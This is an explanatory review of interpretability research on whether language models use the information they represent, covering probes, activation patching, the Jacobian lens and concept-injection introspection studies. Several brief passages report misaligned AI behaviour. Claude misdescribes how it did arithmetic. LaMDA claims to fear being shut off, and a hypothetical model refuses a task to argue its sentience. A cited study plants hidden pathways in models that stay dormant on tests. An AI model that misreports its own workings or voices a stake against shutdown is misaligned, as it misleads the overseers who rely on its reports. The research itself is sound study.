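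Later studies found the same gap in other open models. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) measured how well an observer could read the outlines of objects from each layer. This improved over the first two-thirds of the language model and then dropped steeply, so the model had refined information that its answers didn't reflect. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu et al. (2026) raised the accuracy of models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families without any training, by using the models' deep layers to find the parts of the image that contained the evidence and then highlighting those parts. The highlighting added no new information about the image, so the improvement is good evidence that the models had failed to use information they already had.

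*A failure of Imagination* (2026) compares how models perform on image and text versions of the same tasks. Qwen 2.5 and Pixtral did better with the image, and they failed to use their visual representations when the same problem came as text. People can often picture a room from a description to work out what is next to what, but these models apparently don't do anything equivalent unless further training encourages it.

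In *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models*, Sachdeva, Uppal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on one visual task at a time. Training on one task could improve or harm performance on the others in ways that were hard to predict. At the time, specialised programs still outperformed vision-language models on depth and counting. All of these results come from open models, and the strongest closed models may do better.

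### Combining facts in a single pass

In the experiments with grids and images, the model had to use information in a new way. A more modest form of reuse is combining two facts the model already knows. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) gives the example "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" The model has to get from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono, and each step is called a hop. If the model doesn't write out its reasoning, it has to pass the result of the first hop to the second internally.

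Early results were discouraging. In 2023, Lukas Berglund, Owain Evans and colleagues described the "reversal curse": a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B. In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned models including GPT-4o on invented facts. The models recalled each fact perfectly and could combine the facts when they wrote out their reasoning, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer directly.

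The revised version of the paper, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, reaches a narrower conclusion. Models could combine two invented facts without writing out their reasoning if both had appeared in the same training document or in the same prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with one learned in their original training. The complete failure therefore occurred only when both facts were invented and had been learned separately.

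Success with natural facts also varied with the type of fact. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024), the best results were about 80% when the unstated middle step was a country and 5% when it was a year. A general ability to combine facts shouldn't depend so heavily on their type, so models may have learned to combine them separately for common kinds of question.

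The order of a transformer's layers offers one explanation. If an early layer supplies the fact that Lennon performed "Imagine", a later layer has to supply the name of his wife. A copy of the second fact stored only in an early layer comes too soon to be useful. The model may therefore need to store a fact once in its early layers, for use as a first hop, and again in its later ones. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, tested this by measuring how many facts models of different sizes could learn. Models that answered two-hop questions directly used up capacity as though they had learned each fact twice, whereas models that wrote out the steps seemed to learn each fact once. (The researchers found no sign of the second copy when they tried to decode it.)

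Storage isn't the only obstacle. Earlier work cited in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models often retrieve the middle step correctly but then don't use it in higher layers. In such cases, the model has worked out the name "Lennon" but doesn't use it to answer the question.

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) have since compared how models use facts from memory with how they use facts from the prompt. They tested 15 open models without letting them write out their reasoning, and reported detailed results for three: DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron. The questions chained together real facts, such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. For the memory version, they used a question only if the model could answer each of its parts separately. For the prompt version, they replaced the real names with invented ones and mixed in 16 irrelevant chains.

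All three models answered every two-hop question correctly when the facts were in the prompt. From memory, they answered only 37% to 64% correctly, and no more than 12% at four hops. They knew the facts and could follow this kind of question when given them in the prompt, so they failed to use what they remembered. The models had limits even with the facts in the prompt. Kimi's accuracy fell from 99% at three hops to 58% at five and 29% at six.

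Performance also depends on the form of the question. When Detkov and colleagues gave the same models a list of connections between 50 to 60 randomly named points, the models could nearly always name a neighbour of a given point, but could name a point exactly two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. A random guess would succeed roughly one time in seven. In the questions about films and directors, each hop has a label and leads to a single answer. In the network, the connections have no labels, each point averages about three neighbours, and the model has to exclude points that are only one step away. Perfect scores on two-hop questions about named relations therefore don't show that a model can take two steps through every kind of structure described in its prompt.

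Training makes a large difference. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports tests of models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained from scratch on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years, paired each of them with someone else born in the same year, and asked when one of these other people was born. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time. Only the largest transformers did better, with about 50% correct, and most of this advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text. Changing the wording or the answer format didn't help.

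At the other extreme is GPT-6 Astra. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* includes a test in which the model follows a chain of up to ten lookups in its prompt. Astra answered all 1,000 questions correctly without written reasoning, while GPT-5.5 was right 63% of the time. On facts from memory, Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, using 24 prompts, many of them newly invented. One group of questions asked for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one after whom a certain city's airport is named, and the questions differed in how they identified the city:

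| How the question identified the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The capital farthest down the longest river through Albert Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Astra combines facts from memory much better than Sol, but it still fails in the same way when the chain of facts is longer. It can surely recall where Einstein was born, yet adding that step to a question cut its accuracy from 62% to 20%. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. These estimates come from a small, informal set of questions, with 20 to 50 attempts at each. OpenAI's interface reported no hidden reasoning tokens on any attempt.

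A single pass is harder to define for Astra than for older models because Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which sends its vectors through the same layers more than once before it produces a token. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers* (Raschka) discusses this design and the rumours that Astra uses it. If Astra does loop, a name it retrieves in the first round can reach the early layers in the second. The model could then use a fact stored only in those layers for a later hop, and would not need two copies of each fact. Subramani thinks looping may explain much of the improvement, whereas OpenAI attributes it to the model's greater intelligence.

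## How can one test inside a model whether information is used?

When a model fails to combine two facts, researchers can't tell from its answer whether it retrieved the first fact but didn't use it. To find out, they examine the vectors passed between the model's layers. They can decode information from these vectors, or they can remove or replace it and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

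### Decoding information with a probe

The small classifier that distinguishes Spanish from French passages using a model's internal vectors is a probe. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight and adds the results.

Even a very accurate probe may find information that the model never uses. Suppose the state after some layer of a toy model is the vector (3, 1, 5), and the later layers use only the first and third numbers. A probe can read the second number perfectly, but changing it to 100 wouldn't affect the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, points out that real models can also carry "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

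A powerful probe may also succeed by memorising. To check for this, researchers give each word a random label instead of its true language and train the same kind of probe to predict the random labels. If it scores 95% on the true labels and 90% on the random ones, its success is little evidence of how the model represents language. If it scores only 55% on the random ones, the vectors probably do encode language. This still wouldn't show that the model uses the information, because the second number in the toy model could pass the same check. A failed probe is also inconclusive, since the information may be present in a form that the probe can't detect.

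### Removal and swapping

To test whether a task needs some information, researchers can remove it. In a method called amnesic probing, they take the direction *w* that a linear probe has found and subtract the part of the state *h* that lies along it:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

If the probe's direction *w* is (1, 0, 0), removing it changes the state (3, 1, 5) to (0, 1, 5). A model may encode the same information along several directions, so researchers sometimes train a new probe on what remains and repeat this until no linear probe can recover the information.

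If a model performs much worse after researchers remove some information from it, that is evidence that the task depended on the information. But removing anything can damage a model, so researchers compare the drop in performance with the effect of removing random directions, as Matsutani and colleagues did in their experiments with word grids.

If performance doesn't drop, the model may not use the information, or it may have a backup. For example, two routes might carry "Spanish" to the layers that choose a colleague, and either might be enough. Removing one route at a time would then have no effect, and a researcher who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the model uses neither.

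Replacing information is a more specific test than removing it. If researchers remove "spider" from a model's state, the model may give almost any wrong answer to a question about spiders, as it might if they had simply damaged it. If they replace "spider" with "ant" and the model uses this information, it should give the correct answer for ants, which random damage would rarely produce. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares a pattern that merely reflects a decision to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. If the answer changes to match the replacement, the pattern does affect what the model answers.

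The usual way to swap information is activation patching. Researchers run the model on two inputs that differ in one respect and copy a vector from the first run into the second. Copying the whole vector transfers everything in it, so to test a single piece of information they copy only the part that lies along the relevant direction. A probe can supply that direction, but someone must first choose the concept and collect labelled examples of it.

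### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). The method needs no labelled examples. For each token in the vocabulary, it finds the direction that on average makes the model more likely to say that token, now or later in the text.

The method starts with how a small change in the residual stream at layer *l* and position *t* affects the residual stream at the final layer, both at position *t* and at later positions *t*′. For a small enough change, a table of numbers called a Jacobian matrix describes this effect. Each number gives the change in one entry of the final vector per unit of change in one entry of the earlier vector.

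The researchers average these matrices over all pairs of positions in which *t*′ is at or after *t*, and over a thousand prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like the model's training data:

*J*ₗ = E[∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*)]

Here E stands for the average. The result is one matrix for each layer.

Averaging over many prompts separates the words a model could output from those it is about to output in one particular context. For example, a prompt might tell the model to reply "tea" if the animal is a spider and "coffee" if it is an ant. Strengthening the model's internal direction for spiders makes "tea" more likely on this prompt, but almost no other text connects spiders with tea. If the change raises the score of "tea" by 6 on this prompt and by nothing on 999 others, the average increase is 0.006. The same change may make "spider" more likely in many contexts where the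 model could go on to name the animal. If it raises the score of "spider" by 2 on one prompt in ten and has no effect on the rest, the average increase is 0.2, over thirty times as large.

In practice, far fewer prompts are enough. With ten, the J-lens was already better than two older methods at finding the unstated steps in a model's reasoning.

To read a state *h*ₗ, the researchers skip all the layers after *l* and use the averaged matrix in their place:

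readout = softmax(*W*ᵤ norm(*J*ₗ*h*ₗ))

The product *J*ₗ*h*ₗ estimates what the state contributes, on average, to the final layer. The function "norm" rescales this estimate, as the model does before producing an output. The fixed matrix *W*ᵤ then gives every token a score, and softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The tokens with the highest numbers form a list of words that describes the state.

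These words needn't be likely to come next. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer, gives an example from Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, which has 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the J-lens readout, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and topped the list from layers 22 to 24, although it would make no sense as the next word.

The J-lens is built from causal effects averaged over other prompts, so a readout alone doesn't show that the model uses the information on the current prompt. For instance, "Spanish" appeared in the readout while Claude continued the Spanish passage, but the swap to "French" didn't affect this task.

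### The J-space

Each row of the matrix *W*ᵤ*J*ₗ is the J-lens vector for one token. A model has more tokens in its vocabulary than numbers in its residual stream, so some combination of J-lens vectors can usually reproduce any state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the states that are sums of positive multiples of only a few J-lens vectors. They usually allow up to 25 vectors, roughly the number they found meaningfully active at once.

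The J-space is the set of points that can be reached by adding a limited number of J-lens vectors with non-negative weights. It isn't a separate place in the model, or even a vector space. In three dimensions, if only one J-lens vector were allowed at a time, the J-space would be a set of rays from the origin. If two were allowed, it would also include the flat wedge between each pair of rays, but most of the surrounding space would still lie outside it. The J-space component of a state is the point in the J-space nearest to that state. The rest of the state may contain information that the model uses in other ways.

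### Other ways to read a state

The logit lens, an older method, applies *W*ᵤ directly to a state from the middle of the model, as if the remaining layers did nothing. This works fairly well in late layers but less well in earlier ones, which often represent information in a different format. On the Gemma prompt, "spider" appeared in the logit lens only after layer 26. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, attributes most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens to including effects on later tokens as well as the next one.

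The tuned lens learns a separate adjustment for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. It therefore predicts the next token well but reveals intermediate steps poorly. On a question with the unstated step "Mars" and the answer "red", the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers, while the tuned lens showed "red" almost throughout. When a state contains both "Mars" and "color", the answer is usually "red", so the tuned lens can learn to output "red" before the model has computed it. The J-lens is less prone to this because it measures the effect of a very small change, which doesn't trigger all the processing that normally leads from "Mars" to "red".

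Gurnee and colleagues compared all three lenses on six sets of prompts with a known intermediate step. The J-lens found this step best on every set, although it was the worst at predicting the next token. On multi-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate step changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the direction from either of the other lenses.

A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each of the model's states from a few of them. The directions needn't correspond to tokens, so a sparse autoencoder can find concepts that the J-lens can't. But training it takes a lot of compute, and someone has to work out what each direction represents. According to the review, sparse autoencoders are likely to capture more of the important concepts than the J-lens does, along with many more unimportant ones.

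### From eight legs to six

The J-lens also lets researchers swap one concept for another. In the simplest case, the directions for "spider" and "ant" are perpendicular and have length 1. A state might then be written as (3, 1, 5), where the first number is the amount of "spider", the second the amount of "ant" and the third everything else. Swapping the first two numbers gives (1, 3, 5) and leaves everything else unchanged.

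Real J-lens vectors overlap, so the calculation has to take account of how much they share. If the direction for "ant" were (0.6, 0.8, 0), the state (3, 1, 5) would contain 2.25 units of "spider" and 1.25 of "ant". Exchanging these amounts would give (2.6, 1.8, 5). In general, the new state is

*h*′ = *h* + *V*(σ(*c*) − *c*), where *c* = *V*⁺*h*

The two columns of *V* are the J-lens vectors. The pseudoinverse *V*⁺ gives the amounts *c* of each vector in the state, and σ exchanges the two amounts. If both amounts are close to zero, the swap will hardly change the state, so a failed swap may mean only that the model represents the concept along some other direction.

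Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered "8". The word "spider" was in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appeared in the J-lens readout in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" at every token position, the model's top answer changed to "6".

The swap might have changed the answer directly, without the model using the animal to find the number of legs, if the "spider" vector contained a little of "8" and the "ant" vector a little of "6". To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which each kind of swap took effect. If swapping the animals worked only by changing the number, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. Across questions of this type, swapping the intermediate step (here, the animal) took effect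 about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, which is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step before it has the answer.

The effect also appeared beyond the spider example. On 50 two-step questions, swapping the intermediate for a random alternative of the same kind made the answer that matched the replacement rank first 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

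The result was less clear in another model. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports a partial replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, where swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate. The review suggests that the questions were too easy. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might combine a general direction for Frenchness with one for capital cities and arrive at Paris without first identifying France. Swapping "France" would then change the answer even though the model never took two steps. According to the review, this is unlikely to explain the results in Claude, because swapping the intermediate worked much better than swapping the answer in the layers between the two steps.

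### How interventions can mislead

Interventions are less precise than the examples with perpendicular directions suggest. Suppose a state contains 3 units of the model's true direction for "spider", and the J-lens vector points in a similar direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.8. Removing the component along the J-lens vector leaves 1.08 units of "spider", or 36% of the original amount, and adds 1.44 units along a perpendicular direction that may have nothing to do with spiders. The model might still answer correctly because of the remaining "spider" component, or fail because of the added one.

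The review points out that errors in the J-lens therefore matter more when researchers intervene than when they only read a state. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of the language model Minerva-7B, likewise concludes that the J-lens is mainly useful for reading. In that study, erasing a single direction made 3 of 25 responses worse.

An intervention can also create a state that never occurs naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a simple case. If a model's natural states fill a circle of radius 5 centred on the origin, then (5, 0) and (0, 5) both lie on its edge. Taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (5, 5), which is outside the circle, about 7.1 from the centre. The paper also reports similar shifts with three common methods in real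 models. The spider swap could have the same problem, because it combines "ant" with what the model has extracted from the words about webs, and few texts describe ants that spin webs.

An unnatural state is harmless if the later layers are unaffected by its unusual features. But it can also activate parts of the model that play no role on ordinary inputs, and these may happen to produce the expected answer. Liu and Chen (2026) studied this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so they didn't change the models' normal behaviour. The researchers then ran a standard method that searches for a direction along which swaps give the expected answer. In one task, the models had to choose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". The kinds of pathway that are easiest to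 detect accounted for most of the effect in 81% to 100% of the successful swaps.

Experiments with planted pathways show what can go wrong but don't measure how often it happens. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on abnormal activity in later layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% in one grammar test, but only when Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions that really carried the information. Their check can miss pathways in which each unit stays within its normal range but the combination is unusual. The J-lens is probably less vulnerable than this kind of search, because researchers calculate its directions from general text and don't adjust them to make a particular swap succeed.

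The J-lens is also limited by its vocabulary, because it has one vector per token and many concepts need several tokens. As Barez and colleagues note, the token "photo" in a readout could belong to "photoperiodism" or to many other words. Gurnee and colleagues partly solved this with a template lens. For each of about 12,700 words, they collected passages that the word would naturally complete and averaged the model's states just before the word was due. Swapping the template-lens vector for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from "Russian" to "German", while swapping the J-lens vectors for the first tokens of the two names did not. However, the template lens sometimes skips to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

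Even a complete vocabulary would not show how concepts relate. A readout with "dog", "man" and "bite" doesn't show who bit whom, although the model may represent this in some other form.

The J-lens also detects some kinds of information more readily than others. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that it preferentially finds "coherent features", which are roughly directions along which a small change grows consistently as it passes through the model. If a direction has a large effect in one context and the opposite effect in another, the two would tend to cancel out in the average. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) finds that the average over future outputs breaks down into predictions that involve few concepts and extend only a short way ahead. The J-lens may therefore miss information that a model uses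 only in unusual circumstances or much later in a text.

In roughly the first third of Claude's layers, J-lens readouts are mostly noise. Those layers may contain no information the model could put into words, or they may contain such information in a format the J-lens can't read.

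## Do a model's reports about itself show what it has access to?

Reading a model's internal vectors takes special tools, and it would be far easier to ask the model what it has extracted from an input. Researchers who study people rely on this method. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* points out that verbal report has often served as the main sign of conscious access. If someone walks into a room and says there is a wasp on the curtain, information about the wasp must have travelled from their eyes to their speech, because they would be unlikely to say this otherwise.

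A report is much weaker evidence if the speaker would have said the same thing whether or not it was true. A polite guest, for example, calls the soup delicious whatever it tastes like. The same problem often arises when language models describe themselves. They learned from a vast amount of text in which people describe what they notice, think and feel, so a model can produce the usual words without being in the state they describe.

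### The gaming problem

The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call this the "gaming problem" in an essay on York University's news site, YFile (2023). A system with no feelings is gaming when it uses human-generated training data to mimic behaviour that persuades people it has them, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. For example, in a conversation that the engineer Blake Lemoine leaked in 2022, Google's language model LaMDA wrote that it had a deep fear of being turned off. This would be evidence of fear if a person had written it. But LaMDA's training data contained plenty of information about which descriptions of feelings people find believable, so it could have written the sentence whether or not it felt fear. Andrews and Birch conclude that such statements lose their value as evidence.

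More unusual behaviour wouldn't be much better evidence. Andrews and Birch imagine a model that refuses to write an advertisement for a soldering iron because it would rather convince the user of its sentience, but they point out that their essay will soon be in the training data. They see no such problem with octopuses and crabs, which haven't learned from human text what people find convincing. For AI, they would look for deep features of the architecture that a system can't fake, though they think current theories of consciousness aren't developed enough to identify them.

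Andrews and Birch write about sentience, but the problem also affects access. A model might say it noticed that a letter was in Spanish only because its training text contains similar remarks. The problem is easier to address for access, because researchers can find out independently what a model represents, or put the information there themselves. Training text can explain why a model would claim to detect a thought, but not why it names dust when an experimenter has secretly added a vector for dust, and poetry when the vector is for poetry. Researchers can't run the same check on feelings without first knowing which internal states are feelings.

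Ethan Perez and Robert Long proposed a different approach in 2023, described in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience* (2026). They would train models on questions about themselves to which researchers know the answers, in the hope that the skill carries over to questions about morally significant states. It may not carry over far. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), Ferrara trained models to report certain injected states, and they did so perfectly on new tasks. When Ferrara injected other states, the models reported no injected state in many cases and, in most of the rest, named a similar state from their training.

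### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A model's account of how it does arithmetic can be wrong. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. It uses two routes in parallel. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is Claude's answer. But when asked how it got 95, Claude said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

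When the researchers asked Claude how it got this answer, it said it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the calculation in that conversation too and found the same two routes. Claude had learned to add because this helped it predict the right numbers, but its way of explaining addition came from text in which people describe the method they were taught at school.

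The explanation is partly right, since one of the routes does combine the 6 and the 9. But Claude would probably have given the same explanation whatever its circuits had done, so even the correct part is no evidence that it has access to them. The mistake also doesn't show that Claude lacks access to the result. People can't say how they recognise a face, but once they have recognised it, they can use that information in many ways.

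### Reporting an injected concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for separating informed reports from plausible ones. The report must be accurate. It must be grounded, meaning that it would have changed if the internal state had been different. The state must influence the report internally, so the model can't have worked out its state by reading its own output. The model must also represent the fact that it is in the state, and not just produce a word that the state makes likely. Lindsey has only indirect evidence that this last condition is met.

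The experiments use a technique called concept injection. To get a vector for "dust", Lindsey recorded a model's internal state just before it replied to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average state for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials, Lindsey added the vector to the residual stream. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the concept.

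Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. Anthropic's released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. After injections in later layers, Opus sometimes mentioned the concept without reporting anything odd, or reported it only afterwards. It once denied detecting a thought, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and then corrected itself. Weak injections usually went undetected, while very strong ones made the model ramble about the concept or produce garbled text.

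Opus 4 and 4.1 did best of the models in the study, all of which are old as of late 2026. Among the others, more capable models didn't consistently do better. Some versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals gave many false alarms. So did base models, which have had no training as assistants, and none of them identified concepts more often than it gave false alarms. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* later traced the change from this behaviour in one open model, OLMo, to the stage where it learned from pairs of better and worse answers.

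The claim to have detected something is more informative than the name of the concept. Adding a vector for "dust" makes a model more likely to write "dust" in almost any reply, so it might complete "the thought is about" correctly without having noticed anything. To say "yes" before naming the concept, it has to respond to the presence of the injection. Lindsey also injected the vectors during unrelated questions whose answer was no and found no increase in yeses, so they don't seem to have made Opus more inclined to say yes to everything.

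Opus's reports also depended heavily on the question. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, injecting a concept raised the rate of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested any awareness of the concept. G.Y., the blindsight patient, depended on the experimenter's question in a similar way.

### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

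A model that detects an injection may still be guessing which concept was injected. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the best layers, Qwen3-235B detected 54% of injections and Llama 3.1 405B detected 32%, with no false alarms, but neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". The wrong guesses were unrelated to the right answers, whereas a model with partial information about the concept should make related guesses, such as "toast" for "bread".

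Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it was. They compare this to Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 view that people often invent explanations of their own mental processes. Some of the detections are doubtful. At certain layers, injections made Qwen as likely to say that another model had received a thought as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a layer where it did better, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Its detection rate was higher than both figures, so a tendency to say yes doesn't explain all of the detections.

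Other experiments suggest that models can sometimes report where a change was made, as well as that one was made. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, injected a concept at one of ten positions in a fixed text and asked for the position. With concepts that had worked well in earlier trials, three open models averaged between 44% and 66% correct, compared with 10% for guessing. The researchers scored only the first token of the answer, so the models couldn't have got the position from their own writing. When random vectors of the same size were injected instead, accuracy was below chance. But the rate of false alarms varied a lot with the format of the answer. With the digits in shuffled order, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered "none" on only 13% of the trials without an injection.

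Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, tested naming in models that also take images. They showed Gemma 3 27B a plain grey picture and injected a concept as it replied. It gave the exact word 31% of the time when they asked about injected thoughts, but only 3% when they asked for the first word that came to mind. The injected vector's general tendency to make its own word more likely can't easily explain this difference, although words like "apple" may have competed with that word more under one question than the other. Of the five models that could do both tasks, only Gemma named the concept more often when asked about injected thoughts.

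Gemma was less good at telling where a concept came from. In Lindsey's experiments, Claude models could often copy a sentence correctly and also name an unrelated concept that Lindsey had injected while they read it. Gemma said it could see the injected concept in 23% of the grey pictures, and in 51% when the injection was twice as strong. The rate at which it correctly reported the concept as a thought fell from 35% to 3% if the picture showed some other object, using a slightly looser measure than the exact word. When the researchers injected a visual direction for pizza at the image tokens, Gemma described pizzas in a photograph of a zebra.

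### What models know about grammar

Injected concepts are artificial, so other researchers have compared a model's answers with knowledge that it uses all the time. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, used pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, like "the keys are here" and "the keys is here". They measured a model's preference both by the difference between the log probabilities it assigned to the two sentences and by asking it which sentence was better English.

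The 21 open models did well by both methods, but the methods often disagreed about particular pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.25. The correlation between the strengths of the two preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within the same model.

Song and colleagues then tested whether a model's answers matched its own probabilities better than they matched another model's. Similar models have similar probabilities, so the researchers included models that differed only in their random starting values, and they controlled for similarity. With that control, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than another model's. A second experiment, in which the models chose between two possible next words, gave the same result.

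This analysis could miss real self-access, however. Suppose a model's answers do draw on its probabilities, but with so much random error that the two correlate at only 0.2. The answers will then correlate at 0.18 with another model's probabilities if the two models' probabilities correlate at 0.9, and at 0.10 if they correlate at 0.5. Because this correlation is proportional to the models' similarity, controlling for similarity removes the model's advantage in predicting itself. The weak agreement within each model is better evidence that its answers draw little on its probabilities, though the probabilities also depend on things other than grammar, such as how common the words are.

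An earlier study by Felix Binder and colleagues suggested the opposite. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and its predictions were more accurate than those of a second model trained on the first one's behaviour. Song and colleagues reply that the two models may have been different kinds of learner, and that their own study looked for self-knowledge that appears without special training. They also acknowledge that a null result in open models does not rule out a positive one elsewhere.

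*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) stresses the same limitation, but also considers what would follow if Song and colleagues are right. A model's judgements about grammar might then draw on explicit knowledge that is separate from what it uses to write. The model would be like a fluent native speaker who has also memorised the rule about adjectives, as a foreign student might. Stating the rule would show that the model has access to the rule, but not that it has access to whatever makes its sentences grammatical.

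### Where the reports come from

Gurnee and colleagues looked for the part of a model's internal state that determines what it reports. They told Claude to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before Claude answered "Soccer", that word appeared strongly in the J-lens readout. When they swapped the J-lens direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", Claude said it had thought of rugby.

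That result is close to what one would expect, because J-lens directions are by definition those that make a model more likely to say a word. The researchers therefore tested whether other parts of the representation could change the report too. They extracted a full vector for each concept by Lindsey's method and split it in two. The J-space part was the best approximation they could build from 16 J-lens directions, and it typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. The remainder was everything else. They then repeated the swap with each part, at the same overall strength, over fourteen categories:

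| What the researchers swapped | New concept among the top five answers |
| --- | --- |
| Pure J-lens directions | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% |

The remainder might have a small direct influence on reports, which would explain the 5%. Or later layers might compute the concept from the remainder and write it into the J-space, which then produces the report. To find out which, the researchers swapped the remainder again while holding the relevant J-lens components at their values from a normal run, at every position and layer. This kept the concept from entering the J-space, and the effect fell to zero.

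The control is less decisive than it seems because, in a model's last few layers, J-lens directions nearly coincide with the directions that determine the scores of the next word. Holding the J-lens directions fixed in those layers would suppress the report whatever route the information had taken. The gap between 59% and 5% doesn't depend on the control, but it does partly depend on how the J-lens selects directions.

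A version of the injected-thought experiment provides better evidence that the J-space holds information for later report. The researchers added the J-lens direction for "lightning" while Claude was reading the user's message. Claude didn't name lightning until the point in its reply where it had to say what the thought was about. If the direction had only made Claude more likely to say the word, the word could have appeared anywhere in the reply. Across the concepts tested, Claude reported the injected one in most trials.

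### Correct, wrong and missing reports

A correct report is good evidence of access if it varies with the internal state and the model couldn't have got the answer from the prompt, its own earlier output or what people usually say. It is evidence of access only to what the report gets right. A model that says "yes, apple" when the concept was bread has correctly reported a change but misidentified the concept. Reporting is also only one of many ways to use information, so a correct report doesn't by itself show that the model can use the information flexibly.

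Asking a model about information may also give it access it didn't have before, as in Stich's example of the men who hadn't noticed a woman's enlarged pupils. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage that called for an adjective next. When they asked for the next word, Claude supplied an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared in the J-lens readout. When they instead asked, before the same passage, what part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared in the readout at three positions as Claude read the passage. A correct answer to the second question therefore doesn't show that the information was available for report while Claude was answering the first.

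A wrong report can be evidence for or against access, depending on what caused it. Claude's account of carrying the 1 probably didn't depend on its internal calculation. In another experiment, Lindsey made Opus 4.1 appear to have answered "bread" where the word made no sense, then asked whether it had meant to. It replied that the word was an accident. When Lindsey injected the concept of bread at a point before the answer, it replied that the word was intentional. This second reply was false, since Lindsey had written the word, but the change in reply followed a change in the model's earlier internal state, so information about that state must have reached the report.

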